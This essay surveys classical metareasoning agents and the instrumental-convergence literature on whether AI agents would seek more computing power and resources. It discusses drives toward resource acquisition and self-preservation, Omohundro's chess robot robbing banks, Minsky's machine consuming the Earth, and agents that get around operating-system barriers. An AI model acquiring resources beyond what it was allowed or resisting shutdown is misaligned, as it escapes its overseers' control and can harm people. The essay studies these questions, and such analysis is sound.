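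### Horvitz on hardware

Horvitz had considered a longer list of possible self-knowledge in 1987. The proposal to include "knowledge about the reasoner" had three stores of information. A strategy base would describe how well different procedures performed, a utility base would specify how to combine speed, accuracy and other aspects of performance into one value, and a resource base would record how much value is lost through delay in typical situations. The description of the resource base doesn't mention processors or memory, despite the name.

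The paper's definition of a resource was much broader. It included any costly commodity that reasoning requires, such as time or memory, and information that could guide the reasoning. Horvitz added that any hardware feature that money could improve might count as a resource, such as the processor's clock rate (the number of cycles it completes per second) or its instruction set (the basic operations it can carry out). Decisions about resources could therefore include how much to invest in hardware when designing a system, as well as how to divide time and memory while it runs.

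Hardware is also part of the paper's formal definitions. Let $r_c(S,P,\gamma)$ be the resources that strategy $S$ needs to solve problem $P$ completely, where $\gamma$ is background information about the agent, including its hardware. If the agent actually spends $r_a$, the resource fraction is

$$r_f = \frac{r_a}{r_c(S,P,\gamma)}$$

In the example of the patient with low blood pressure, Protos spent 9 of the 865 seconds that a complete analysis would have taken, or about 1%. On a machine twice as fast, the same 9 seconds would have been about 2%. The right denominator under the definition depends on the hardware, but an agent that had measured its run times could use that denominator without a description of the hardware.

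Horvitz came closest to putting a value on better hardware when comparing whole agents. Over a period $t$, the value of agent $A$ is

$$\sum_i t\,f_i\,\big[V_d(A,P_i)+\Delta V_c(A,P_i)\big]$$

where $f_i$ is how often problems of type $P_i$ arise, $V_d$ is the value of the agent's best default action, and $\Delta V_c$ is the net improvement from its best computation. A full comparison, according to the paper, should also count the expense of setting up the hardware, maintaining it and acquiring the agent's knowledge.

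Suppose a hospital's monitoring system makes 1,000 decisions a year, and a faster processor would raise the average net improvement per decision from 3 points to 4. The processor would be worth 1,000 points a year, which the hospital can compare with its price and upkeep. Whoever chooses between the agents can make this calculation, and the monitoring system does not need to make it. The formula assumes the problems are independent of one another and of the agent that handles them. In the dissertation, Horvitz concedes that the model's independence assumptions often fail.

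The 1987 paper concentrates on how to allocate resources within a "predefined reasoning system" and doesn't develop these ideas about hardware, though it acknowledges that a general theory would also have to consider how long-term investment in hardware affects short-term decisions. This limit was reasonable because the paper was mainly about urgent decisions, such as how to treat a patient who is struggling to breathe, when there is no time to get a new processor.

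### A robot and its power supply

The only agent in the 1987 paper that might keep track of a power supply is a hypothetical robot. When it chooses its next goals, it may have to consider how far away its electrical power and oil are and how easily it can reach them. It may also consider the location of crates it could stack, how quickly it can make a new plan, and how far it is from other robots that might need or offer help.

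This robot would represent more about its own situation than any of the four systems in the table. Both its power supply and its planning speed are on the list, but Horvitz doesn't connect them, for example by noting that planning uses electricity too. The robot appears only briefly, to illustrate that a planner may have to balance several considerations. Horvitz repeats the example almost unchanged in the dissertation, calling the power and oil "costly".

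### The value of an infinitely fast computer

Horvitz also recognises in the dissertation that using memory can have a disadvantage, because memory that an operating system gives to one procedure is unavailable to the others. But the dissertation concentrates on the harm caused by delay, and Horvitz holds processing speed constant when testing how much metareasoning improves decisions.

The tests did include an estimate of the value of unlimited speed. After Protos made a recommendation, a reporting feature could compare the recommendation's value with that of the action "an infinitely powerful computer" would have chosen immediately. When Protos took nine seconds to recommend treating the patient for fluid loss, both values were 0.72, so a faster computer would have made no difference to two decimal places.

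In a second case, with different observations and a higher penalty for delay, Protos took 89 seconds and again recommended treating for fluid loss. The infinitely fast computer would have recommended treating for heart failure. That recommendation was worth 0.23 and Protos's was worth 0.21, so unlimited speed would have added 0.02. Solving every subproblem on the actual machine before acting would have been worth only 0.18.

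The Protos software could therefore calculate the benefit of more computing power, at least in the extreme case. This calculation requires the exact probability of heart failure, which Protos could get only by solving all 108 subproblems. The result was for the researcher evaluating the program, and Protos didn't have it when it decided whether to keep computing.

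## Why might an agent that pays for computing be expected to seek more of it?

After Protos recommended a treatment, its reporting feature could work out how much better an infinitely fast computer would have done. If an agent had that figure while it was still choosing what to do, and could choose to obtain a faster computer, it would seem to have a reason to do so. In 2007 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument about advanced AI systems of any design.

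All computation and physical work use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an agent with more of these resources can achieve almost any goal more fully. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore try to obtain more of them, and to get more out of those it has, even if its programmer never thought of this. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

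Not every AI system maximises expected utility, so Omohundro needs a reason to think that advanced ones would. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expects that a self-modifying system would find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of arguments of this type. But the case for expecting a metareasoning agent to seek more computing doesn't depend on them, because its designer built it to maximise expected utility minus the cost of its computing.

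### Using resources well and getting more of them

Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) distinguishes an efficiency drive from an acquisition drive. An agent with the first does the same tasks with the same resources but uses them better. An agent with the second obtains more resources. (The talk also describes drives towards self-preservation and creativity.)

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the drives for efficiency and resource acquisition to a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Efficiency leads the robot to improve its search algorithm, since it makes the improvement once and benefits in every later game. But the robot would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro therefore expects it to try to acquire both, if necessary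 by breaking into computers and robbing banks, because its utility function counts only chess wins.

The efficiency drive comes with a rule that Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. An agent should divide its resources so that a small addition to any one use would add the same expected utility as a small addition to any other. If a little more memory would help more than a little more processing, for example, the agent should shift hardware from processing to memory. Dean and Boddy's robot at the conveyor belt follows much the same rule when it gives each slice of processor time to the object where that time will gain the most.

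A metareasoning agent therefore already has a large part of the efficiency drive. It tries to get as much as it can from a given amount of computing, though it may not rewrite its algorithms. It could do this perfectly without ever trying to increase that amount.

The same utility measure can still favour getting a faster computer. The earlier route planner achieved a net value of 57.6 points on its own computer and 73.8 on one twice as fast, so the faster computer is worth 16.2 points per route. Suppose that obtaining it would cost the equivalent of 500 points. A planner that expects to plan at least 31 more routes, and counts the results of all of them, would gain by getting it, while one that counts only the current route would lose about 484 points. The first planner would need an action that obtains the computer and a way to predict how much the computer would add, but it wouldn't need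 an additional goal.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help an agent succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include survival, better technology and more resources.

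Bostrom also separates efficiency from acquisition. He counts faster algorithms for given hardware as better technology, and additional computers, which could run the agent faster or for longer, as resources. He has reservations about the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. In his account, an agent seeks resources because it has worked out that they would help.

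An agent with a modest goal might still seek more computing. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again. Each check helps less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking has no relevant cost and nothing else would be more useful.

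An agent that pays for its computing stops checking its work when another check would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a correct batch is worth 1 point, there is a 1% chance of a fault, and each check finds and fixes 90% of any remaining faults. The first check is worth 0.009 points, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If a check costs 0.0005 points, the agent stops after two. If the price falls to 0.00005, it runs a third. The price therefore limits the checking, but it also gives the agent a reason to look for cheaper computing if the search costs little.

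Bostrom describes several cases in which acquiring more resources wouldn't be worthwhile. An agent may lack the technology to collect resources efficiently or to turn them into anything useful, or competitors may already have taken what is available. More intelligence may not be worth acquiring for an agent that can get reliable expert advice, or whose thinking takes too much time or storage. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

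### Minsky's machine

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts an extreme example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. Proving the hypothesis is a harmless goal, but it gives the machine no reason to value the Earth except as building material.

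Charging the machine for its computing would not necessarily save the Earth, because a price per second of processor time generally doesn't include the harm done by building the computers.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler setting and steered the work towards one where two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. The result shows that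 AI can help to prove the hypothesis without taking over the Earth's resources, but it doesn't test Minsky's prediction, which concerns a machine that pursues the proof by itself and by any means available.

### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it follows the best strategy available.

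Suppose the agent doesn't care what state region $i$ is in. If it can collect resources there without any lasting loss, then some optimal strategy does so, because the extra resources can't make things worse. This is a weak result, since a strategy that leaves the region alone might be just as good.

The stronger theorem applies when the resources would be useful elsewhere, and it allows the agent to care somewhat about region $i$. Let $u$ be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from outside them. Let $U(b)$ be the value of a strategy $b$ for those regions that uses resources from region $i$, and let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference between the values the agent places on the best and worst states of region $i$. If collecting the resources pays for itself and doesn't interfere with $b$, and if

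$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

then every optimal strategy takes some action in region $i$ that produces resources. The agent may value the region, but it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s it ends up with, possibly weighted by region.

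In an example with two regions of three bits each, the agent values 1s in the first region, where every bit is 0, and doesn't care about the second. If it leaves the second region alone, it can score at most 1 point, by burning one bit in the first region to change another. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can change all three in the first and score 3. By the theorem, it would still take resources from the second region if it cared about that region's state, provided that less than 2 points were at stake there.

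Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that the agent knows what every action will do, finds the best possible strategy without using any time or resources, and cares only about the final state.

Under this last assumption, an agent has no use for a faster processor, because it already finds the best strategy instantly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this and suggest that an incentive to acquire computing power may be one of several that apply only to agents with bounded rationality, which they leave to future work. Their model could imitate a faster processor by letting the agent act once every hundred turns at first, and more often after it obtains a certain resource, but they consider this somewhat ad hoc. The theorem therefore supports the claim that agents will seek matter and energy more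 directly than the claim that they will seek computing power.

### Keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about options rather than resources. Thorstad (2026) explains the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, then criticises the conclusions that Turner and colleagues drew from it.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever it likes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two places, and in four of them the 3 is in the room. A patient agent will therefore enter the room in those four cases and shut down in the other two.

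The theorem generalises this. Suppose one choice opens up a copy of every future that another choice does, and perhaps more, and the agent can't reach those futures in any other way. Then the first choice is optimal under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents that give later rewards almost as much weight as earlier ones would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

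### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often combine. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

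The second claim may not follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. Similarly, a program that advises on one patient might give better advice if it took processor time from another patient's monitor, but it may not do so if its utility function counts both patients.

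Omohundro could accept this, since a drive is only a tendency that operates unless something counteracts it, and the 2013 article recommends giving AI systems goals that counteract such drives. The disagreement is about how often an agent's other goals would be enough to do this. Thorstad thinks that language models, which learn from a wide range of human writing, are unlikely to acquire goals as crude as those in the standard examples. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model can recognise the moral problem, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could act.

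Thorstad also objects to Turner and colleagues' method of counting arrangements of rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options makes most arrangements favour a crime, without making a crime any more likely. To predict what an agent will do, one needs to know how it came to have its values.

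Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under at least as many arrangements as either of the other options. If that is a good prediction, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. But if the prediction fails because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

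A chess program that used spare money to rent a second processor would be seeking more computing without threatening anyone, so the question about metareasoning does not require catastrophic pursuit. The relevant claim is Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad accepts that people commonly pursue money and other forms of power to a moderate degree.

### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. Each option leads to a position from which the agent can bring about certain lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent has more power in a position that gives it a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another, to represent complete ignorance of its goals.

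Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery that the second does, and some others. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing could have this effect, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had objected to a similar approach, arguing that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, the claim that power is useful is trivial. Tarsney replies that the formal results have further consequences, such as a willingness to take risks. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.5 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.6, and a failed attempt to reach that position leaves the agent with 0. The agent gains on average by trying if the chance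 of failure is below one in six.

Gallow's objection still applies to real computers, which cost money to buy and run. The agent has to give up something else to get one, and Tarsney acknowledges that most choices involve trade-offs of this kind. In many of these choices, neither option gives the agent more power in a sense that would predict which one it chooses.

Tarsney proves this with an example that can be simplified to four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6. If an agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, the first option is worth 1 to it and the second 5/6. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, the first option is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. No ranking of the options by power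 can therefore predict which one an agent will choose without some information about which kind of agent is more common.

The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting behavior in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such control.

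These limits apply to an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals. The designer of a metareasoning agent usually knows them, because they are part of the design. The designer can then calculate whether more computing is worth its price, as with the route planner, without asking what most possible agents would do.

### What an agent needs before it will seek more

Supporters and critics disagree about how many agents would seek resources and how far they would go. Their arguments rely on the same three conditions, although none of these works sets them out as a shared list.

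The agent must have a way to acquire the resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, at least one available action must produce more resources than it uses, and in Tarsney's, some branch of the agent's decision tree must lead to a more powerful position. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warns that a barrier in the operating system might not stop an intelligent system from modifying itself, because the system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. But it could get past the barrier only by using abilities it already has.

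The agent must also foresee the benefit. More memory might help a chess program, but the program can't seek memory for that benefit if it has no information about memory. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such opportunities. The agents in the formal models recognise all of them because they know what every option leads to.

Finally, the agent must care about outcomes that come late enough for the resources to affect them, which usually means outcomes beyond the present task. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts with a goal that extends into the future, and Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources covers only patient agents. The present task can be enough when resources are cheap and arrive quickly. The route planner would gain by paying 10 points for a computer twice as fast, even for a single route, if it could use the computer immediately.

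An agent that meets all three conditions may still decide against acquiring more computing because the price is too high or because getting it would harm something else it values.

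## Why did the classical agents not seek more computing?

Nobody seems to have tested the classical metareasoning agents for a drive to acquire resources, perhaps because their specifications already imply that they would not have one. The explanation below is an inference from those specifications and from later work on incentives. No published source appears to make the whole argument.

An agent might not seek more computing for any of three reasons:

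- **No action.** Nothing the agent can do would get it more computing.
- **No incentive.** The agent could get more, but would be no better off by its own measure.
- **No competence.** The agent could get more and would benefit, but it can't work this out or carry out the plan.

These explanations have different implications for stronger agents. Extra ability could make up for a lack of competence, but it wouldn't give the agent new actions to choose from or change what it stands to gain.

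### Useful but out of reach

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise way to tell a missing action from a missing incentive. They draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one point for the agent's decision and others for its utility and the rest of the world. A variable $X$ has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how $X$ behaves:

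$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\,g}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $g$ is a rule for setting $X$, and $U_g$ is the utility when $X$ follows that rule. This doesn't require the agent to have any means of setting $X$. An instrumental control incentive does require it, because the agent must be able to affect its utility by influencing $X$ through its own decision.

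Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It would benefit from controlling the opinions its users held before they arrived, but no post can change those. It can change the opinions users form while reading, so it may have an incentive to shape them. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to the utility.

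For the Othello program MGSS2, only the second half of that path exists, from the variable to the utility. A faster processor would have improved its results by letting it search more positions in the same time, but no move on an Othello board changes the processor's speed. Processor speed therefore had value of control for MGSS2, but the program had no instrumental control incentive to change it.

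A diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how strong the incentive is, which depends on the numbers.

### Buying a faster machine

The best of Russell and Subramanian's three decision procedures is the slow one when each second subtracts 0.05 from the value. It has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds, so its net value is 0.35 per episode.

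Suppose the agent can buy a machine twice as fast. The slow procedure would then take 3.5 seconds and have a net value of 0.525, a gain of 0.175 per episode. The machine costs 1 unit, on the same scale as quality. It arrives at once, and the agent keeps it.

| Episodes | Total without buying | Total after buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.475 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| 6 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 7.00 | 9.50 |

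An agent should buy the machine only if it adds up its results over six or more episodes. This agent has the same preferences as the original one, which wanted good answers and counted every second against them. The example adds only the option to buy and a longer horizon.

The new option can't leave a competent agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that extra options can't lower the best value an agent can attain, provided the old options remain available on the same terms and keep the same value. It also warns that acquiring a resource in practice may take time or provoke a response from others, which can reduce the benefit. If the new machine took two episodes to arrive, buying it would bring a net gain only from the eighth.

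### The limit in a single decision

The most a better computer can be worth in one decision follows from the metalevel decision process. Let $V$ be the net value an optimal agent expects on its present machine, and $V'$ the net value it would expect on a better one. The agent can always act without computing, so $V$ is at least $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the expected utility of the option that looks best now. No computer can help more than learning the true utility of every option immediately and at no cost, so $V'$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i]$. Therefore

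$$V' - V \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

The right-hand side is the value of perfect information, which also limits how many computations an optimal agent runs on average. The new machine can't be worth more than this, however fast it is.

An agent that already computes well gains less from more computing power. In the earlier choice between two treatments, perfect information was worth 0.125 before any simulations. With simulations at 0.01 each, the agent could already expect 0.577 after costs, and knowing the true success rate would raise this only to 0.625. An infinitely fast computer would be worth about 0.048 to this agent, so it should not pay 0.05 for one.

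The limit rises with the stakes. If every utility in the treatment problem were a thousand times as large, perfect information would be worth 125 units instead of 0.125. A single decision can therefore justify a very large computer if enough depends on it, which is why Minsky's machine could have reason to use up the Earth for one proof.

The derivation also assumes that the agent uses the computer only to choose among options it already has. A computer might be worth more if it could discover a third treatment, or if the agent could sell it afterwards.

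### Many decisions, or a goal with no end

A computer that the agent keeps can help with later decisions too. If the agent faces $n$ separate decisions like the first, the limit is $n$ times as high. In the treatment problem, an infinitely fast computer that cost 1 unit would be worth buying if the agent faced at least 21 such decisions.

An agent may also give less weight to later results. Suppose it values each episode at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before and expects the episodes to continue indefinitely. A machine that gains $\Delta$ per episode is then worth

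$$\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \cdots = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\Delta = 0.175$ and a price of 1, the agent should buy if $\gamma$ is above 0.825. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the sum grows without limit, so a sufficiently patient agent would pay any finite price. This fits the conjecture by Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad criticises, that very patient agents typically accumulate resources.

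Even so, a fixed number of episodes limits the total, because the slow procedure can't earn more than 0.7 per episode however fast it runs. The first doubling of speed adds 0.175 per episode, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before.

An open-ended goal can reverse this pattern. Suppose nothing is deducted for computing, but another episode is always ready to start, and the agent wants the highest total in an hour. With any of the three procedures, it earns 0.1 per second on the original machine, or 360 an hour. It would earn 720 on a machine twice as fast and 1,440 on one four times as fast. The first doubling adds 360 and the second adds 720, so each is worth more than the last. If the agent gives up 1 unit to get the machine that is twice as fast, the extra earnings make up for it in ten seconds.

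This version has no explicit penalty for computing, but time is still valuable because each second spent on one episode delays all the others.

### What a price on computing does

Putting a price on computing reduces how much of it an agent uses, but also gives the agent a reason to want cheaper computing. The table shows what the machine that is twice as fast would be worth at different prices per second.

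| Cost per second | Net value, original machine | Net value, faster machine | Gain per episode | Buying pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.665 | 0.035 | Episode 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.175 | Episode 6 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Episode 3 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | Episode 6 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

When there is no penalty for taking time, the agent has no reason to buy the faster machine, because the slow procedure gives the same answer on either one. Up to a penalty of 0.10, the gain from the faster machine is 3.5 times the penalty. Above 0.10, no procedure is worth running on the original machine, but the slow one is still worth running on the faster machine until the penalty reaches 0.20.

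If each second of computing subtracts two points instead of one, the earlier route planner uses less computing but would benefit more from a faster computer. The best run time on its own computer falls from 27.9 seconds to 17.9, while the value of a computer twice as fast rises from 16.2 points per route to 22.4.

The benefit of a faster machine also depends on whether computation has a cost per second or per operation. Russell and Subramanian's examples of a cost per second include keeping a taxi waiting, and a faster machine shortens the wait. If the cost were per operation, the slow procedure would cost the same on both machines, and doubling the speed would gain nothing. The agent would then benefit from a machine with a lower cost per operation.

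A designer could also charge the agent rent on the faster machine. If the rent were more than 0.175 per episode, the machine would not be worth acquiring, however many episodes followed. This would discourage acquisition in a way that a charge for each second of thinking doesn't.

The classical agents couldn't change the cost of computation either. In Horvitz's 1987 example, a physician decided in advance how quickly delay would reduce the value of an answer. In the metalevel decision process, the cost is a constant. An agent that could lower it would often benefit, because it could keep its old policy and each computation would cost less. In the treatment problem, the optimal agent runs 2.8 simulations on average, so cutting the cost of each by 0.001 would gain it at least 0.0028 per decision. It didn't seek this gain because it had no action that would lower the cost.

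### Testing each feature

Several features of the classical designs might explain why their agents didn't acquire computing. Removing just one often changes nothing, because the others remain. For instance, a version of MGSS2 whose objective covered its next thousand games could still choose only Othello moves.

A stricter test would start with an agent that has none of these features, such as one that can buy the faster machine and expects to use it for 20 episodes, and then add one feature at a time.

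| The only classical feature the agent has | Could it still acquire more computing? |
|---|---|
| No action that affects its access to computing | No |
| A fixed machine | Yes, if it can use another computer |
| A price on computing, set from outside | Yes, and the price may be the reason |
| Episodes that reset | Yes, if the benefit comes within one episode |
| A world model that omits the machine | Yes, by trial and error |
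| Short lookahead | Yes, if the benefit comes soon enough |
| Learning done outside the agent | Yes, by planning or because the outside process favours it |

Only the restriction on actions is enough by itself to explain why the classical agents did not seek more computing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states the point formally. If no causal path leads from an agent's decision to an outcome, the agent can't bring that outcome about, intentionally or otherwise, even if it is very capable and would benefit greatly.

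The restriction has to cover object-level options as well as the metalevel. In the metalevel decision process of Hay and colleagues, the agent can only run a computation or stop. When it stops, it takes an object-level option, and the definition doesn't limit what these options are. If one were to buy a faster computer, and its utility included the benefit to later decisions, the agent might compute for a while, then stop and buy it. This doesn't arise in the published examples because their options, such as Go moves, have no effect on the computer.

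The argument from missing actions also depends on the designer's list of actions being complete, and it may not be. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' stories about evolving programs that defeated the researchers' intentions or exposed bugs they didn't know about. Through such a bug, a program designed only to print a move might be able to claim more memory.

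### A fixed machine and an incomplete world model

A fixed machine seems to be an equally firm barrier to getting more computing. Russell and Subramanian's definitions use the faster machine $kM$ only to compare programs, and no program has an action that turns its own machine, $M$, into $kM$.

The definitions put no such limit on the environment. It could contain a second computer, and the agent could send it a problem as an action and then perceive the answer. The agent's program would still run on $M$, but much of its computing would happen elsewhere. A fixed machine therefore prevents the agent from upgrading its hardware, but not from using another computer. The mail sorter couldn't use one because its only actions were to send a letter to a bin or reject it.

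An agent that doesn't know its machine is fixed might also try to improve it, and so seek more computing even though it could never get any.

If an agent's world model leaves out the machine it runs on, the agent can't work out that a faster processor would help, so it can't plan to get one for that reason. But it could still learn to get one by trial and error. Suppose an action labeled "action 17" happens to double the agent's speed. If the agent occasionally tries this action and records which actions lead to better results, it may come to prefer action 17 without ever representing a processor.

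### How far ahead the agent looks

Resetting episodes and short lookahead both make a lasting purchase less attractive. Russell and Subramanian's episodic environments return to a randomly chosen starting state after each decision, and only the score carries over. If a reset also took away the new machine, the machine could add only 0.175 in value, so the agent wouldn't buy it for 1 unit. For 0.10, the agent would still buy one in every episode, raising the net value of each episode from 0.35 to 0.425.

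An agent that looks only one episode ahead makes the same choice. It would refuse the machine at a price of 1 unit, even if it would keep the machine for 20 episodes, and would buy it at 0.10 units.

An agent using the myopic rule in metareasoning looks ahead even less, since it considers only the next computation. To get a new machine, an agent might have to order one, wait for delivery and install it. None of these steps alone would improve its current decision, so if it valued each step as if it would act immediately afterwards, it would never place the order.

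Experiments with learning programs suggest that short lookahead is an unreliable safeguard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. In one test, an agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own choice from the previous round. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperated therefore averaged 0 points per round, while one that always defected averaged −0.5.

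Like buying the computer, this means giving something up now for a larger benefit later. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so they should have defected. Agents that used a basic learning method almost always did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent's learning rule still counted only the current reward, but selection favored behavior with longer-term benefits.

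Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes led to cooperation without any outer process. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round. It therefore estimated that cooperating was about as good as defecting. These agents observed nothing about the state of the game and had no model of why their rewards varied, so an agent can learn to make an investment that it doesn't represent.

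Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This works somewhat like a reset, because the learner loses the benefit of its own investment. The swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the basic method, though one combination of a small population and frequent selection still produced cooperation up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. These mixed results are weaker evidence about true resets, because a true reset would leave no benefit for any learner.

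### Learning outside the agent

Russell and Subramanian's learning method finishes before the agent starts work, so the agent can't discover while working that some action leads to faster computing. But it could still plan to buy faster computing if its program already contained the relevant facts.

In the population-based experiments, a selection process outside the individual learners introduced behaviour that their own short-sighted learning would have avoided. Outside learning therefore protects against agents acquiring more computing only if that process doesn't reward it. Russell and Subramanian's method met this condition because it estimated each procedure's quality from single episodes, and no procedure could affect the machine. A method that compared whole agents by their totals over 20 episodes could have favoured agents that bought faster machines, if any had been able to.

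### Were the programs simply too weak?

An obvious objection is that the details of these agents' action lists and horizons hardly matter, because the agents were small programs from the 1980s and 1990s that wouldn't have sought more computing under any design. MGSS2 played Othello and Protos recommended treatments, and neither could have planned the purchase of a computer.

An agent's competence affects whether it pursues an incentive. In the news simulation, a recommender could improve its accuracy by changing its users' interests or driving some users away, which made the remaining clicks easier to predict. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and reduced them below that level. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive.

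But much weaker programs have gained computing time when their design gave them a way to get it. Avida, a system created at Caltech in 1993, contains small programs that copy themselves and evolve. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes processor time as their main resource, without which none can survive. Each program gets a basic allowance according to its length, and those that develop certain abilities get a bonus. The extra time lets a program copy itself sooner, so programs like it can spread without needing to represent the bonus or plan for it.

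EURISKO is a closer comparison because it kept records of its own computing. The program (Lenat 1983) looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from number theory to the design of fleets for a space-war game, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. It recorded the average time and memory that each of its functions used, and set time limits for its tasks. It also rated its concepts and rules from 0 to 1,000 for usefulness, partly by how little processor time they had wasted. Other things being equal, it favored rules with higher ratings and shorter running times.

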